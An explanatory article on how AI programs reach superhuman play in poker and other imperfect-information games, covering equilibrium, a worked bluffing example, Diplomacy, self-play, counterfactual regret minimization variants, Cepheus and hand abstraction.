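# Superhuman play in imperfect-information and mixed-motive games

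## What changes when players hide information or have partly shared interests?

In imperfect-information games, a player must act without knowing everything that has happened, such as which cards an opponent holds. Poker is the usual example. Others are bridge, mahjong, Stratego (a board game in which the ranks of the enemy's pieces stay secret) and video games such as StarCraft II, where fog hides most of the map. Chess, checkers and Go are perfect-information games because both players see the whole board. Mixed-motive games add another difficulty because the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so both alliance and betrayal can benefit a player. Among these games, AI researchers have studied the board game Diplomacy most.

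Computers overtook the best humans at perfect-information games first. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) recounts how programs from Carnegie Mellon University then beat top players at no-limit poker, Libratus at two-player tables in 2017 and Pluribus at six-player tables in 2019. Size does not explain why poker came after Go. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on another poker program, counts more than 10^160 decision points in two-player no-limit hold'em and about 10^170 in Go. Poker is harder than its size suggests because the right move depends on cards the player cannot see. An opponent's bets are evidence about those cards, but to interpret them the player needs some idea of how the opponent bets with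 each possible hand. That in turn depends on what the opponent believes about the player's own cards.

Most of the poker research concerns Texas hold'em, especially the two-player ("heads-up") no-limit form. Before the deal, both players put forced bets into the pot: one puts in a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow: one before any public cards are dealt, one after three are dealt face up, one after a fourth and one after a fifth. A player facing a bet may fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (match it and add more). A player with no bet to match may also check (bet nothing). "No-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The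 players swap positions after every hand.

Researchers measure win rates in mbb/hand, thousandths of a big blind won per hand. With a $100 big blind, 50 mbb/hand is $5 a hand. According to Moravčík and colleagues, professionals aim to win at least that much from their opponents, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, the average of the big and small blinds.

### Strategies, equilibrium and the minimax guarantee

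An information set contains all the situations that look the same to the player who must act. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) identifies a poker information set by the player's private cards and the public history. Before any betting, a player dealt two aces is in an information set of 1,225 situations, one for each pair of cards the opponent might hold, and must choose actions with the same probabilities in all of them. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, gives the probability of each action in each information set. A pure strategy always takes the same action in the same information set, while a mixed strategy randomises. Chess players have no theoretical need to randomise, but a rock-paper-scissors player who never does is easy to exploit.

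A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opposing strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its best response than an equilibrium strategy does against its own. In rock-paper-scissors at one point a round, the equilibrium is to choose each option with probability one third, which nobody can beat on average. "Always rock" loses a point a round to "always paper", so its exploitability is one point.

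In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum average payoff against any opponent. Suppose that Ann and Bob both play their equilibrium strategies and that Ann wins v on average. Bob's strategy is a best response to Ann's, so he can't win more by switching to another. Ann's average falls only if Bob's rises, so her strategy wins her at least v on average whatever Bob plays.

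If the game is symmetric, v must be zero. If it were positive, Bob could use Ann's strategy to secure the same amount, but two players cannot both come out ahead in a zero-sum game. A single hand of heads-up hold'em is not symmetric, because the dealer acts last in the later rounds. Alternating positions restores the symmetry, because the advantage in one seat cancels the disadvantage in the other. So a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the strategy. John von Neumann proved the underlying minimax theorem in 1928.

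The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose any given hand or match through bad luck. It also requires exactly two players with opposed interests. If Carol joins the game, chips that Bob loses through mistakes may go to her instead of to Ann.

### A bluff, worked in full

Two players contest a pot of 1. The bettor holds a sure winner half the time and a sure loser otherwise, and knows which. The caller knows only these odds. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 1. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 as well. *The Endgame in Poker*, by the poker professional Chris Ferguson and the UCLA mathematician Tom Ferguson, solves this game for any pot, bet and chance of holding the winner. The figures below are one case of their formula.

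The bettor should always bet a winner, since checking earns only the pot and betting may earn more. The bettor must still decide what to do with a loser. The table gives the bettor's average winnings for the two pure plans, assuming the pot belongs to nobody beforehand.

| Bettor's plan | Caller always folds to a bet | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff (bet winners, check losers) | 0.5 | 1 |
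| Always bluff (bet every hand) | 1 | 0.5 |

A caller who knows that the bettor never bluffs will fold to every bet, so the bettor wins the pot only with winning hands and averages 0.5. A bettor who always bluffs also averages 0.5 once the caller knows it, because the caller calls every time and the bettor wins 2 with a winning hand (the pot and the caller's bet) and loses 1 with a losing hand.

If the bettor now bluffs with a fraction q of the losing hands, there are q bluffs for every bet with a winning hand. A call risks 1 to win 2 (the pot plus the bluffer's bet), so it earns (2q − 1)/(1 + q) on average. When q is one half, one bet in three is a bluff and a call earns zero on average, so the caller gains nothing by calling more or less often.

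The same reasoning gives how often the caller should call. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff wins 1 with probability 1 − c and loses 1 with probability c, for an average of 1 − 2c. This equals the zero from checking when c is one half. With q and c both at one half, neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The bettor then averages zero with a losing hand. A winning hand earns 1 when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, for an average of 1.5. Since the bettor holds a winning hand half the time, the overall average is 0.75 of the pot, compared with 0.5 for never bluffing.

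The extra quarter comes entirely from the bettor's winning hands, which the caller now has to call half the time because the bet might be a bluff. The bluffs themselves break even. Poker lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the rule for other bet sizes. Against a bet of S times the pot, the caller should call with probability 1/(1 + S), and the bettor should have S/(1 + S) bluffs for every winning hand. For a half-pot bet, the caller should call two times in three, and the bettor should have one bluff for every three winning hands.

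Suppose instead that the bettor bluffs with only a quarter of the losing hands. The caller's best response is to fold to every bet, which leaves the bettor with 0.625 of the pot. The equilibrium strategy earns 0.75 whether the caller always folds or always calls, so the exploitability of bluffing too rarely is 0.125 of the pot. Bluffing with three quarters of the losing hands is equally exploitable, because the caller can then call every bet.

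An equilibrium strategy, however, wins less than it could against weak opponents. A bettor who always bluffed would take the whole pot from someone who always folds, though the bettor's expected payoff would fall back to 0.5 once the opponent started calling. Brown and Sandholm report that all the superhuman programs for two-player zero-sum games up to 2019 came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than trying to detect opponents' weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy would only break even on average. In poker it wins, because human opponents make mistakes that lose chips even against a strategy that doesn't adapt to them.

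### Why a chess program's method fails

A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates what each resulting position is worth if both sides play well from there. If the estimates are perfect, picking the move that leads to the best position is optimal play.

This method fails in the betting game. Suppose a bettor with a losing hand looks one move ahead and knows the exact equilibrium values. Checking and the position after a bet are both worth 0, so the search cannot determine that the bettor should bluff half the time rather than always or never. Always bluffing or never bluffing cuts the bettor's average from 0.75 to 0.5 against a caller who notices. The position after a bluff is worth 0 only while the caller calls half the time. If the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, the caller does best to always call, and the same position is worth −1.

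The value of betting the winning hand depends even more plainly on how the bettor plays losing hands. The bet is worth 1.5 in equilibrium, 1 if the bettor is known never to bluff, and 2 if the bettor is known always to bluff, although the cards, the pot and the bet size are the same in all three cases. The MIT slides call this "reading your own hand" and rank it as the most important skill in poker.

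*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows how searching one move ahead can fail when moves are hidden. It uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win with or against scissors counts double. The equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and every choice has an expected value of zero against it. If a player moves first in secret and searches one move ahead using these values, all three choices look equal, so the search can't recover the equilibrium probabilities. In chess, a strategy for the rest of the game is enough to put a value on a position. With hidden information, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, the value also depends on the strategies that led there, because they determine how likely each hidden hand is. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore concludes that a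 program estimating the value of a poker position needs as input the probabilities of all the hands both players might hold, because the public betting and cards alone don't determine that value.

### Diplomacy and partly shared interests

Diplomacy is a game for seven players, with no cards or dice. Each player commands one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War, on a map with 34 supply centres. Controlling more centres allows a player to keep more armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 wins. Everyone can see where the units are. Each turn begins with negotiation, which can be private, and promises are not binding. The players then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

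All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so an army attacking alone cannot dislodge a unit from its province. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which may belong to another player. For example, a French army in Belgium can dislodge a German army from Holland if an English fleet in the North Sea supports the attack and nobody supports the defence. France gains a supply centre, and England benefits from a weaker Germany and perhaps a favour in return. But England could promise the support and then order the fleet elsewhere. In heads-up poker, a player has no reason to help the opponent or believe anything the opponent says. Diplomacy players rarely advance without trusting someone, so they have to judge which promises are likely to be kept.

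### Human-level, expert-level, superhuman

Claims about game programs depend heavily on which humans the programs are compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes "human-level" to mean roughly the median human, which is a weak standard in a game that the median human has never studied. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a finer scale from Morris and colleagues, which compares programs with skilled adults. "Competent" means the 50th percentile of that group, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, while "superhuman" means outperforming all humans. The scale rates AlphaGo as a virtuoso and its successor, AlphaZero, as superhuman.

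Papers on games use these terms more loosely. Human-level play is about as good as that of ordinary competent players, expert-level play matches or beats professionals, and superhuman play beats the very best. The poker papers show the difference between expert-level and superhuman play. Moravčík and colleagues call DeepStack "expert-level" based on matches against 33 players from 17 countries who described themselves as professionals. Brown and Sandholm call Pluribus superhuman, and each of its opponents had won more than $1 million playing poker. In 2018, Brown and colleagues described DeepStack's opponents as "non-elite". They were a rival team, but their judgment fits how the two sets of opponents were recruited.

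Nobody can test a program against every human, so in practice "superhuman" means that the program beat some strong players over some number of hands. Such a result doesn't show low exploitability, which means losing little even to an opponent who plays the best counter-strategy. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for Dota 2 (a team battle game) and StarCraft II beat top players who later, with more experience, learned to beat them. Outside zero-sum games, the meaning of "superhuman" is itself uncertain, as *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) observes. A Diplomacy player's result depends on how six other people treat that player, so a program could be the best tactician and still finish last because the others united against it.

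### Self-play

Pluribus learned its strategy without any record of human play, through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. It began by acting at random and gradually shifted towards actions that did better against its earlier versions. Developers have also used forms of self-play to train strong programs for backgammon, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, though the algorithms differ considerably.

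Hidden information makes the simplest form of self-play cycle without settling on an equilibrium. Suppose each side of the betting game switches in turn to a best response against the other's latest plan. Against a bettor who never bluffs, the caller learns to fold. The bettor then learns to bluff every time, the caller learns to call every time, and the bettor stops bluffing, which returns both to where they started. Over one full cycle, however, the bettor has bluffed with half the losing hands and the caller has called half the bets, so the average of their plans is exactly the equilibrium. The match is exact partly because of the even numbers in the example, but the idea of averaging carries over to other games. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy from counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play algorithm behind most strong poker programs, approaches an equilibrium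 even when the game is far too large to work out by hand.

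## How does a program learn a hard-to-exploit strategy by playing itself?

The players in the betting game cycled because each switched entirely to whatever beat the opponent's latest plan. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) adjusts more gradually. For every action in every information set, it keeps a running total of regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action than by playing as it did. The program then plays actions with high totals more often, and its final strategy is the average of all the strategies it used during training.

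### Regret matching

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, gives each action a probability proportional to its positive regret. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a game. Suppose Ann plays rock and loses her dollar to Bob's paper. Paper would have earned her 0 and scissors 1, instead of −1, so her regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game she therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, and does not play rock.

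If she plays scissors and Bob plays rock, her regrets for this game are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Her totals become 1, 3 and 2, so her next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. An action with a negative total gets probability zero. If no total is positive, she plays each action with equal probability.

Regret matching alone is a poor way to play a real opponent, because if Bob knew Ann's method, he could work out her next probabilities and exploit them. It is useful in self-play, where both sides follow the rule and a program keeps the average of each side's strategies. Suppose Ann wins w per game on average during training and each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned Ann more than w + ε against the strategies Bob used. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against those strategies in turn as it does against their average, so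 Ann cannot earn more than w + ε against Bob's average strategy. Because Bob's gains are Ann's losses, the same reasoning shows that he cannot hold Ann's average strategy below w − ε. When the two average strategies play each other, neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching, so the pair is a 2ε-equilibrium. As ε falls towards zero, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium.

### Counterfactual regret

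Unlike rock-paper-scissors, poker involves a sequence of decisions. Treating each complete plan for the whole game as a single action is impractical because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Even Kuhn poker, a teaching game with three cards and at most one bet of one chip, has six information sets per player and two actions in each, so each player has 2^6 = 64 plans. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 3 × 10^14 information sets.

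In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed how to run regret matching separately in each information set instead. Their method needs a measure of what an action is worth at one point in the game. For a player at information set I, the counterfactual value of action a is

v(I, a) = Σ π(h) × u(h, a), summed over every situation h in I.

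Here u(h, a) is the player's average payoff if it takes action a in situation h and both sides then follow their current strategies. The weight π(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's actions would lead to h if the player always chose the actions that lead there. The value of the information set, v(I), is the average of v(I, a) weighted by the player's current action probabilities. The counterfactual regret for one iteration is r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I), and regret matching uses the sum of these regrets over all iterations so far.

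The value is "counterfactual" because the weight leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I. In Kuhn poker, a first player who currently always bets never reaches the decision that follows a pass and an opponent's bet. If the weight included the player's own actions, it would be zero at that decision, and the player would never learn how to respond. Passing might then look bad only because the player responds badly to the bet.

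### One iteration, worked through

The betting game from the previous section, with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, has a tree small enough to work through by hand. It has three information sets: the bettor with a winner, the bettor with a loser, and the caller facing a bet. The caller's payoff is 1 minus the bettor's.

Both players start by choosing each action half the time. The bettor is dealt a winner with probability 1/2, so the payoffs for holding one are weighted by 1/2. Checking a winner earns 1, and betting it earns 1.5 on average against a caller who calls half the time. The counterfactual values are therefore 0.5 for checking, 0.75 for betting and 0.625 for the current strategy. Each action's regret is its value minus the strategy's value, which is −0.125 for checking and 0.125 for betting, so the bettor bets every winner from the next iteration on. With a loser, checking earns 0 and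 a bluff earns 1 or −1 equally often, so both regrets are zero.

The caller's information set contains two situations, a bet with a winner and a bluff. Each has a weight of 1/4, the probability of the deal times the probability that the bettor bets. Folding earns 0. Calling loses 1 against a winner and earns 2 against a bluff, so its counterfactual value is −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. The current strategy is worth 0.125, so the regrets are −0.125 for folding and 0.125 for calling.

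The table continues the calculation. Each row shows the regret totals at the start of an iteration and the probabilities that regret matching derives from them.

| Iteration | Loser: check regret | Loser: bluff regret | Bluff probability | Caller: fold regret | Caller: call regret | Call probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
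| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0 |

The caller starts calling every bet, so the bettor stops bluffing. The caller then starts folding, and the bettor bluffs again. The strategies keep swinging, which is why Neller and Lanctot warn that CFR's last strategy is not the one that approaches equilibrium. Over these seven iterations, the average bluffing probability is 24% and the average calling probability is 39%, still well short of the equilibrium's 50%.

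A plain average works here because each player acts at most once in a hand. In longer games, the average at an information set weights each iteration's strategy by the player's own probability of reaching it. Otherwise, an iteration in which the player almost never reached it would count as much as one in which the player always reached it.

### Why small regrets in each information set are enough

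The equilibrium argument requires a player's regret over the whole game to be small, but CFR reduces regret separately at each information set. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets over all of that player's information sets.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, the only possible regret is about that decision. At an earlier decision, the regret from that point on is at most the regret about the immediate choice plus the positive regrets at the player's next possible information sets. Repeating this step back to the start counts each information set only once if players never forget what they have seen and done, because only one sequence of the player's own earlier decisions can then lead to each information set.

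Regret matching drives down each local regret at a known rate, which gives the bound

average regret ≤ D × N × √A / √T,

where D is the difference between the largest and smallest payoff, N is the player's number of information sets, A is the largest number of actions in any of them and T is the number of iterations. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. In the betting game, the bettor has D = 3, N = 2 and A = 2, so after 10,000 iterations the bettor's average regret is at most 0.085. The caller, with one information set, has a limit of 0.042. Neither player can then gain more than about 0.13 of the pot by deviating from the average strategies.

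In large games, CFR can do far better than the bound guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it on a simplified version of limit hold'em that grouped similar cards together and had about 1.65 × 10^12 game states, a hundred times more than researchers had previously solved. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability within the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, or 2.2 mbb/hand, since the small bet in limit hold'em equals the big blind. The general bound would still have allowed regrets of tens of thousands of small bets. They also proved a much tighter bound for poker, which does not depend on how finely the program groups the cards.

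*Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) shows that the proof also holds if each information set uses a learning rule other than regret matching, as long as that rule's average regret falls to zero. Most faster versions of CFR therefore keep the same structure and change the learning rule.

### Sampling part of the tree

Plain CFR visits the whole game tree in every iteration. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this by drawing one set of cards at random each time, which reduced the tree to 18,496 game states per iteration. This sampling makes each update noisier. In their analysis, the number of iterations needed rises roughly in proportion to Y, the number of card groups on the last betting round, but the computation per iteration falls by a factor of nearly Y². Although the program had visited each state less than 2.5 times on average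 after 200 million iterations, its strategy was exploitable by less than 13 mbb/hand in the simplified game.

In 2009, Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea as Monte Carlo CFR. One version, external sampling, tries every action for the player being updated and samples one action for the opponent and for chance. Another, outcome sampling, follows a single hand from start to finish. To keep its estimates correct on average, it divides each sampled payoff by the probability of having sampled it, so rarely sampled lines of play occasionally produce very large values. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Libratus and Pluribus both used variations of Monte Carlo CFR to compute their blueprints, the coarse strategies for the whole game prepared in advance, because the full tree was too large to traverse even a moderate number of times.

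### Forgetting, discounting and predicting

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ (2014) makes three changes to CFR. It resets negative regret totals to zero after each iteration, gives later strategies more weight in the average, and updates the players in turn so that one responds to the other's newest strategy. CFR+ later produced Cepheus, the program that came close to solving limit hold'em.

The table above shows why resetting helps. By iteration 4, the bettor's total regret for bluffing has fallen to −0.75. The caller then starts folding, but the bettor needs three more iterations to bring that total above zero and bluff again. If the program resets negative totals to zero and changes nothing else, one good iteration makes the total positive, so bluffing resumes in iteration 5 instead of 7.

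Early iterations cause another problem because their strategies are close to random and can produce huge regrets. Suppose three actions always score 1, 0 and −3,000. In the first iteration, a player choosing at random loses about 1,000 on average, so the first two actions both get regrets of about 1,000. The first action gains only 1 per iteration on the second, so regret matching takes about 1,400 iterations to stop choosing the second. Linear CFR multiplies the regrets from iteration t by t, so the first iteration soon counts for little, and in this example it needs only about 50 iterations.

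Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's discounted CFR (2019) generalises linear CFR. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its update rule. Before adding the regrets of iteration t, the program multiplies each positive regret total by (t − 1)^α / ((t − 1)^α + 1). It multiplies each negative total by the same expression with β in place of α, and the running sum for the average strategy by ((t − 1)/t)^γ. Setting all three exponents to 1 gives linear CFR. Setting β to 0 halves the negative totals in every iteration, which is gentler than CFR+'s reset to zero.

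*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) introduced Predictive CFR+, which adds a forecast of the next iteration's regrets. The program assumes they will be about the same as the latest ones and chooses a strategy as if it had already added them to its totals. The forecast affects only that choice, and the program adds the real regrets to the totals afterwards. If the opponent's strategy changes slowly, the forecast is accurate and the player reacts one step sooner. According to *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026), Predictive CFR+ has been the fastest variant on most benchmark games but does worse than some others on those based on poker.

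### Why taking turns speeds up learning

Updating the players in turn instead of at the same time routinely makes CFR+ ten to a hundred times faster. A common explanation is that the second player sees the first player's new strategy before responding, which acts as a perfect forecast. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) tested this with a predictive algorithm whose second player also saw the first player's new strategy, but used it as a one-off forecast instead of adding it to the regret totals.

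The two algorithms performed differently, although the explanation implies they should not have. Li and Huang measured the gap of each pair of average strategies, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses. On a family of two-by-two games, the predictive algorithm's gap was 5 to 154 times larger than the alternating one's. After 20,000 iterations on 47 small games in table form, the median gap was about 41 times larger with ordinary simultaneous updates than with alternation, and about 33 times larger with the one-sided forecast.

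Li and Huang attribute the difference to the regret totals. Information added to these totals accumulates, and as they grow, each new piece changes the strategy less, so play settles down. The predictive algorithm uses each forecast once and then discards it, and its totals can stay close to zero. When they do, even a tiny forecast switches the player from one pure strategy to another.

Their analysis also gives an exact formula for the gap. When the players update simultaneously, the gap equals the sum of their average regrets. When they alternate, it equals that sum minus the average amount the first player gains from each strategy update against the opponent's current strategy. This gain is never negative with CFR+'s local rule. Lower regrets accounted for a median of 60% of the speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale.

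Alternation is not always best. Algorithms that make forecasts for both players had smaller median gaps on the 47 games, although alternation did better in other kinds of games, including ones with several stages. Li and Huang's theorem separating alternation from the one-sided forecast rests on an assumption that they checked numerically but could not prove, and they tested only small games.

### Faster guarantees and doing without the average

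For a long time, CFR was slower in theory than other methods for solving zero-sum games. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations. Since the early 2000s, researchers have known algorithms with a 1/T rate, which need only ten times as many, but these have lagged behind CFR on large games. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 hypothesis by Chakrabarti and colleagues that methods like CFR owe much of their speed to scale invariance. Multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change how regret matching plays, so nobody has to tune a step size to the game.

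In 2023, Farina and colleagues showed that predictive regret matching can converge slowly too. They noted that a player's regret totals can shrink. The smaller the totals, the more each new regret changes the strategy. The strategy then swings widely and becomes harder for the opponent's algorithm to predict. In one game with only three actions per player, this limits convergence to the 1/√T rate. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, IREG-PRM+, shifts the forecast just enough to stop the totals from shrinking. It needs no tuning and reaches the 1/T rate for average strategies in zero-sum games that consist of a single simultaneous choice. On benchmark games it matched or beat predictive regret matching.

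The same paper makes progress on convergence without averaging. If the current strategy approached equilibrium by itself, a program wouldn't need to store a running average, which for a large game is another table as big as the regrets. Ordinary CFR+ doesn't guarantee this, because its strategies can keep cycling while their average converges. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best of IREG-PRM+'s individual strategies approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, and they extend the result to CFR in games with several stages. This is weaker than proving that the last strategy converges, because a program may have to check its past strategies to find a good one. The extension also assumes an equilibrium in which both players take every action with positive probability. Even the betting game fails this condition, because a bettor who sometimes checked a winner would earn less. In the paper's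 experiments, however, the last strategy often converged much faster than the average.

### Neural networks in place of tables

All of these versions store numbers for every information set, which is impossible in the largest games unless someone first shrinks the game. Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the table of regrets with a neural network. In each iteration it plays through sampled parts of the game, stores the regrets and trains a new network from scratch to predict the total regrets from the player's cards and the betting. Because similar situations produce similar inputs, this network can estimate regrets in information sets the program has never visited. A second network learns the average strategy.

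Deep CFR works best with a simulator that can restart the game from any position. The later algorithms DREAM and ESCHER learn only from complete sampled hands, which makes the estimated regrets very noisy. DREAM trains another network to predict payoffs and subtracts its predictions, so only the prediction errors add noise. ESCHER uses a similar network but samples the updated player's actions from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't have to divide by small sampling probabilities.

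These programs imitate plain or linear CFR, and Xu and colleagues explain why the faster variants are harder to imitate. In plain CFR, a regret total is a sum over all iterations, so a network can learn it from a large store of past samples in any order. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero as it runs, so the result depends on the order in which regrets arrive. Xu and colleagues' algorithms therefore discount the previous network's totals, reset the negative ones, add the new samples, and train the next network on the result. They don't need to keep regret samples from earlier iterations.

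Xu and colleagues also changed what the network predicts, from counterfactual regret to the advantage, which is how much more an action earns than the current strategy once the player has reached that information set. Counterfactual regrets include the probability that the opponent and chance bring about the situation. After a long sequence of unlikely bets, that probability might be one in a million, so a network predicting these regrets would have to learn values of vastly different sizes. One version of their method imitates a discounted form of CFR+, and another adds a network to make the forecast used in predictive CFR+. They report faster convergence than earlier algorithms that learn without a simulator, and better results in matches in a large poker game.

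### Running CFR in seconds

Strong poker programs also run CFR during a hand, when they have only seconds to work out a more detailed strategy for the current situation. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) split each iteration into seven stages and ran them on several processor threads at once, with a graphics chip evaluating the positions where the search stops. On a single desktop machine, five threads made the solver 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than one thread in the betting rounds after the first public cards. Each iteration took about 47 to 54 milliseconds on a tree with more than a billion histories. Given the same amount of time, the solver's strategy was about one-seventh as exploitable as that of PokerRL, an open-source solver. Li and Huang say this is fast enough for hundreds of iterations per decision, although at 50 milliseconds each, a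 five-second limit allows about 100.

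## When is a poker game small enough to solve, and how is a larger one shrunk?

CFR can solve a poker game only if computers can store numbers for every decision in the game and update them many times. Heads-up limit hold'em, the smallest poker game that people play competitively, is close to the largest that can be solved this way. Merging hands that differ only in their suits reduces its 3.19 × 10^14 information sets to 1.38 × 10^13. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved the game with a program called Cepheus.

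### Cepheus

In limit hold'em, ordinary CFR's regret totals and average strategy would take 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. Cepheus needed less than 11 terabytes, according to the extended version of the paper by Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017). The researchers rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them by about 13 to 1. They also left out the average strategy, because the latest strategy from CFR+ became steadily harder to exploit in practice. When they computed an average as a check, it was more exploitable than the latest strategy.

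Even 11 terabytes was too much for the machines' main memory, so the researchers split the game into 110,565 parts and kept them on disk. Each of 199 machines loaded its parts one at a time, updated them and saved them, while another machine handled the start of the game. One iteration took about an hour. The run of 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days and 900 core-years.

The final strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb/hand. Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play is too short to detect the remaining exploitability with 95% confidence. They define a lifetime as 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result over a lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 mbb/hand. An opponent who plays the best counter-strategy and has a true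 edge of 1 mbb/hand would therefore have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. This puts the threshold for essentially solving the game at about 1 mbb/hand.

The solution also settles some arguments about the game. The dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand if both sides play perfectly. Cepheus opens by calling only 0.06% of the time, which agrees with conventional wisdom. As the dealer, it also almost never makes the last allowed raise in the first round, even with two aces, although some strong players do so with many hands.

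### Why no-limit hold'em is too large

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted about 6.4 × 10^161 information sets in the heads-up no-limit game used at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research programs play each other. That game has blinds of $50 and $100 and $20,000 in chips per player. Standard CFR would need about 10^138 yottabytes of memory to solve it (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes), and compressing the stored values 13 to 1 would make no practical difference.

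Nearly all of this size comes from the choice of bets. In the competition's 2009 game, the blinds were $1 and $2 and each player started with $400. Players in the larger game also start with 200 big blinds, so the two games are nearly the same to a human. But bets must be whole dollars, which allows up to 400 bet sizes in the 2009 game and up to 20,000 in the larger one. The 2009 game therefore has only 1.4 × 10^48 information sets. Johanson points out that a program gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when each player has $20,000.

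When a poker game is too large to solve directly, researchers use CFR to solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, and play the resulting strategy in the real game. Information abstraction merges information sets, usually by grouping hands, and action abstraction removes some of the bets.

### Merging hands without losing anything

Before any public cards appear, the ace and king of spades have the same value as the ace and king of hearts. Merging such hands is a lossless abstraction, because an optimal strategy for the smaller game is also optimal in the original. This merging reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit and 78 in different suits.

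Later in the hand, the saving approaches a factor of 24, the number of ways to rename four suits. Johanson counts about 56 billion combinations of private and public cards on the last round, which reduce to 2.4 billion. According to *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018), lossless abstraction let researchers solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game whose tree has 3.1 × 10^9 nodes. No-limit Texas hold'em is too large for a factor of 24 to make much difference.

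### Grouping similar hands

Lossy abstraction groups hands that are merely similar into buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. The simplest measure of similarity is equity, the chance of winning if the hand goes to a showdown against a random opposing hand. One bucket might hold hands with equities of 50% to 55%, and the next those with 55% to 60%.

Equity doesn't measure how a hand may develop. Suppose three hands each have a 50% chance of winning before the next public card. Hand A stays at 50% whatever the card is. Hand B rises to 60% after half the possible cards and falls to 40% after the rest. Hand C becomes a certain winner after half the cards and a certain loser after the others. A player should play A and B similarly, but C is a draw, so its owner will know on the next round whether to bet heavily or give up.

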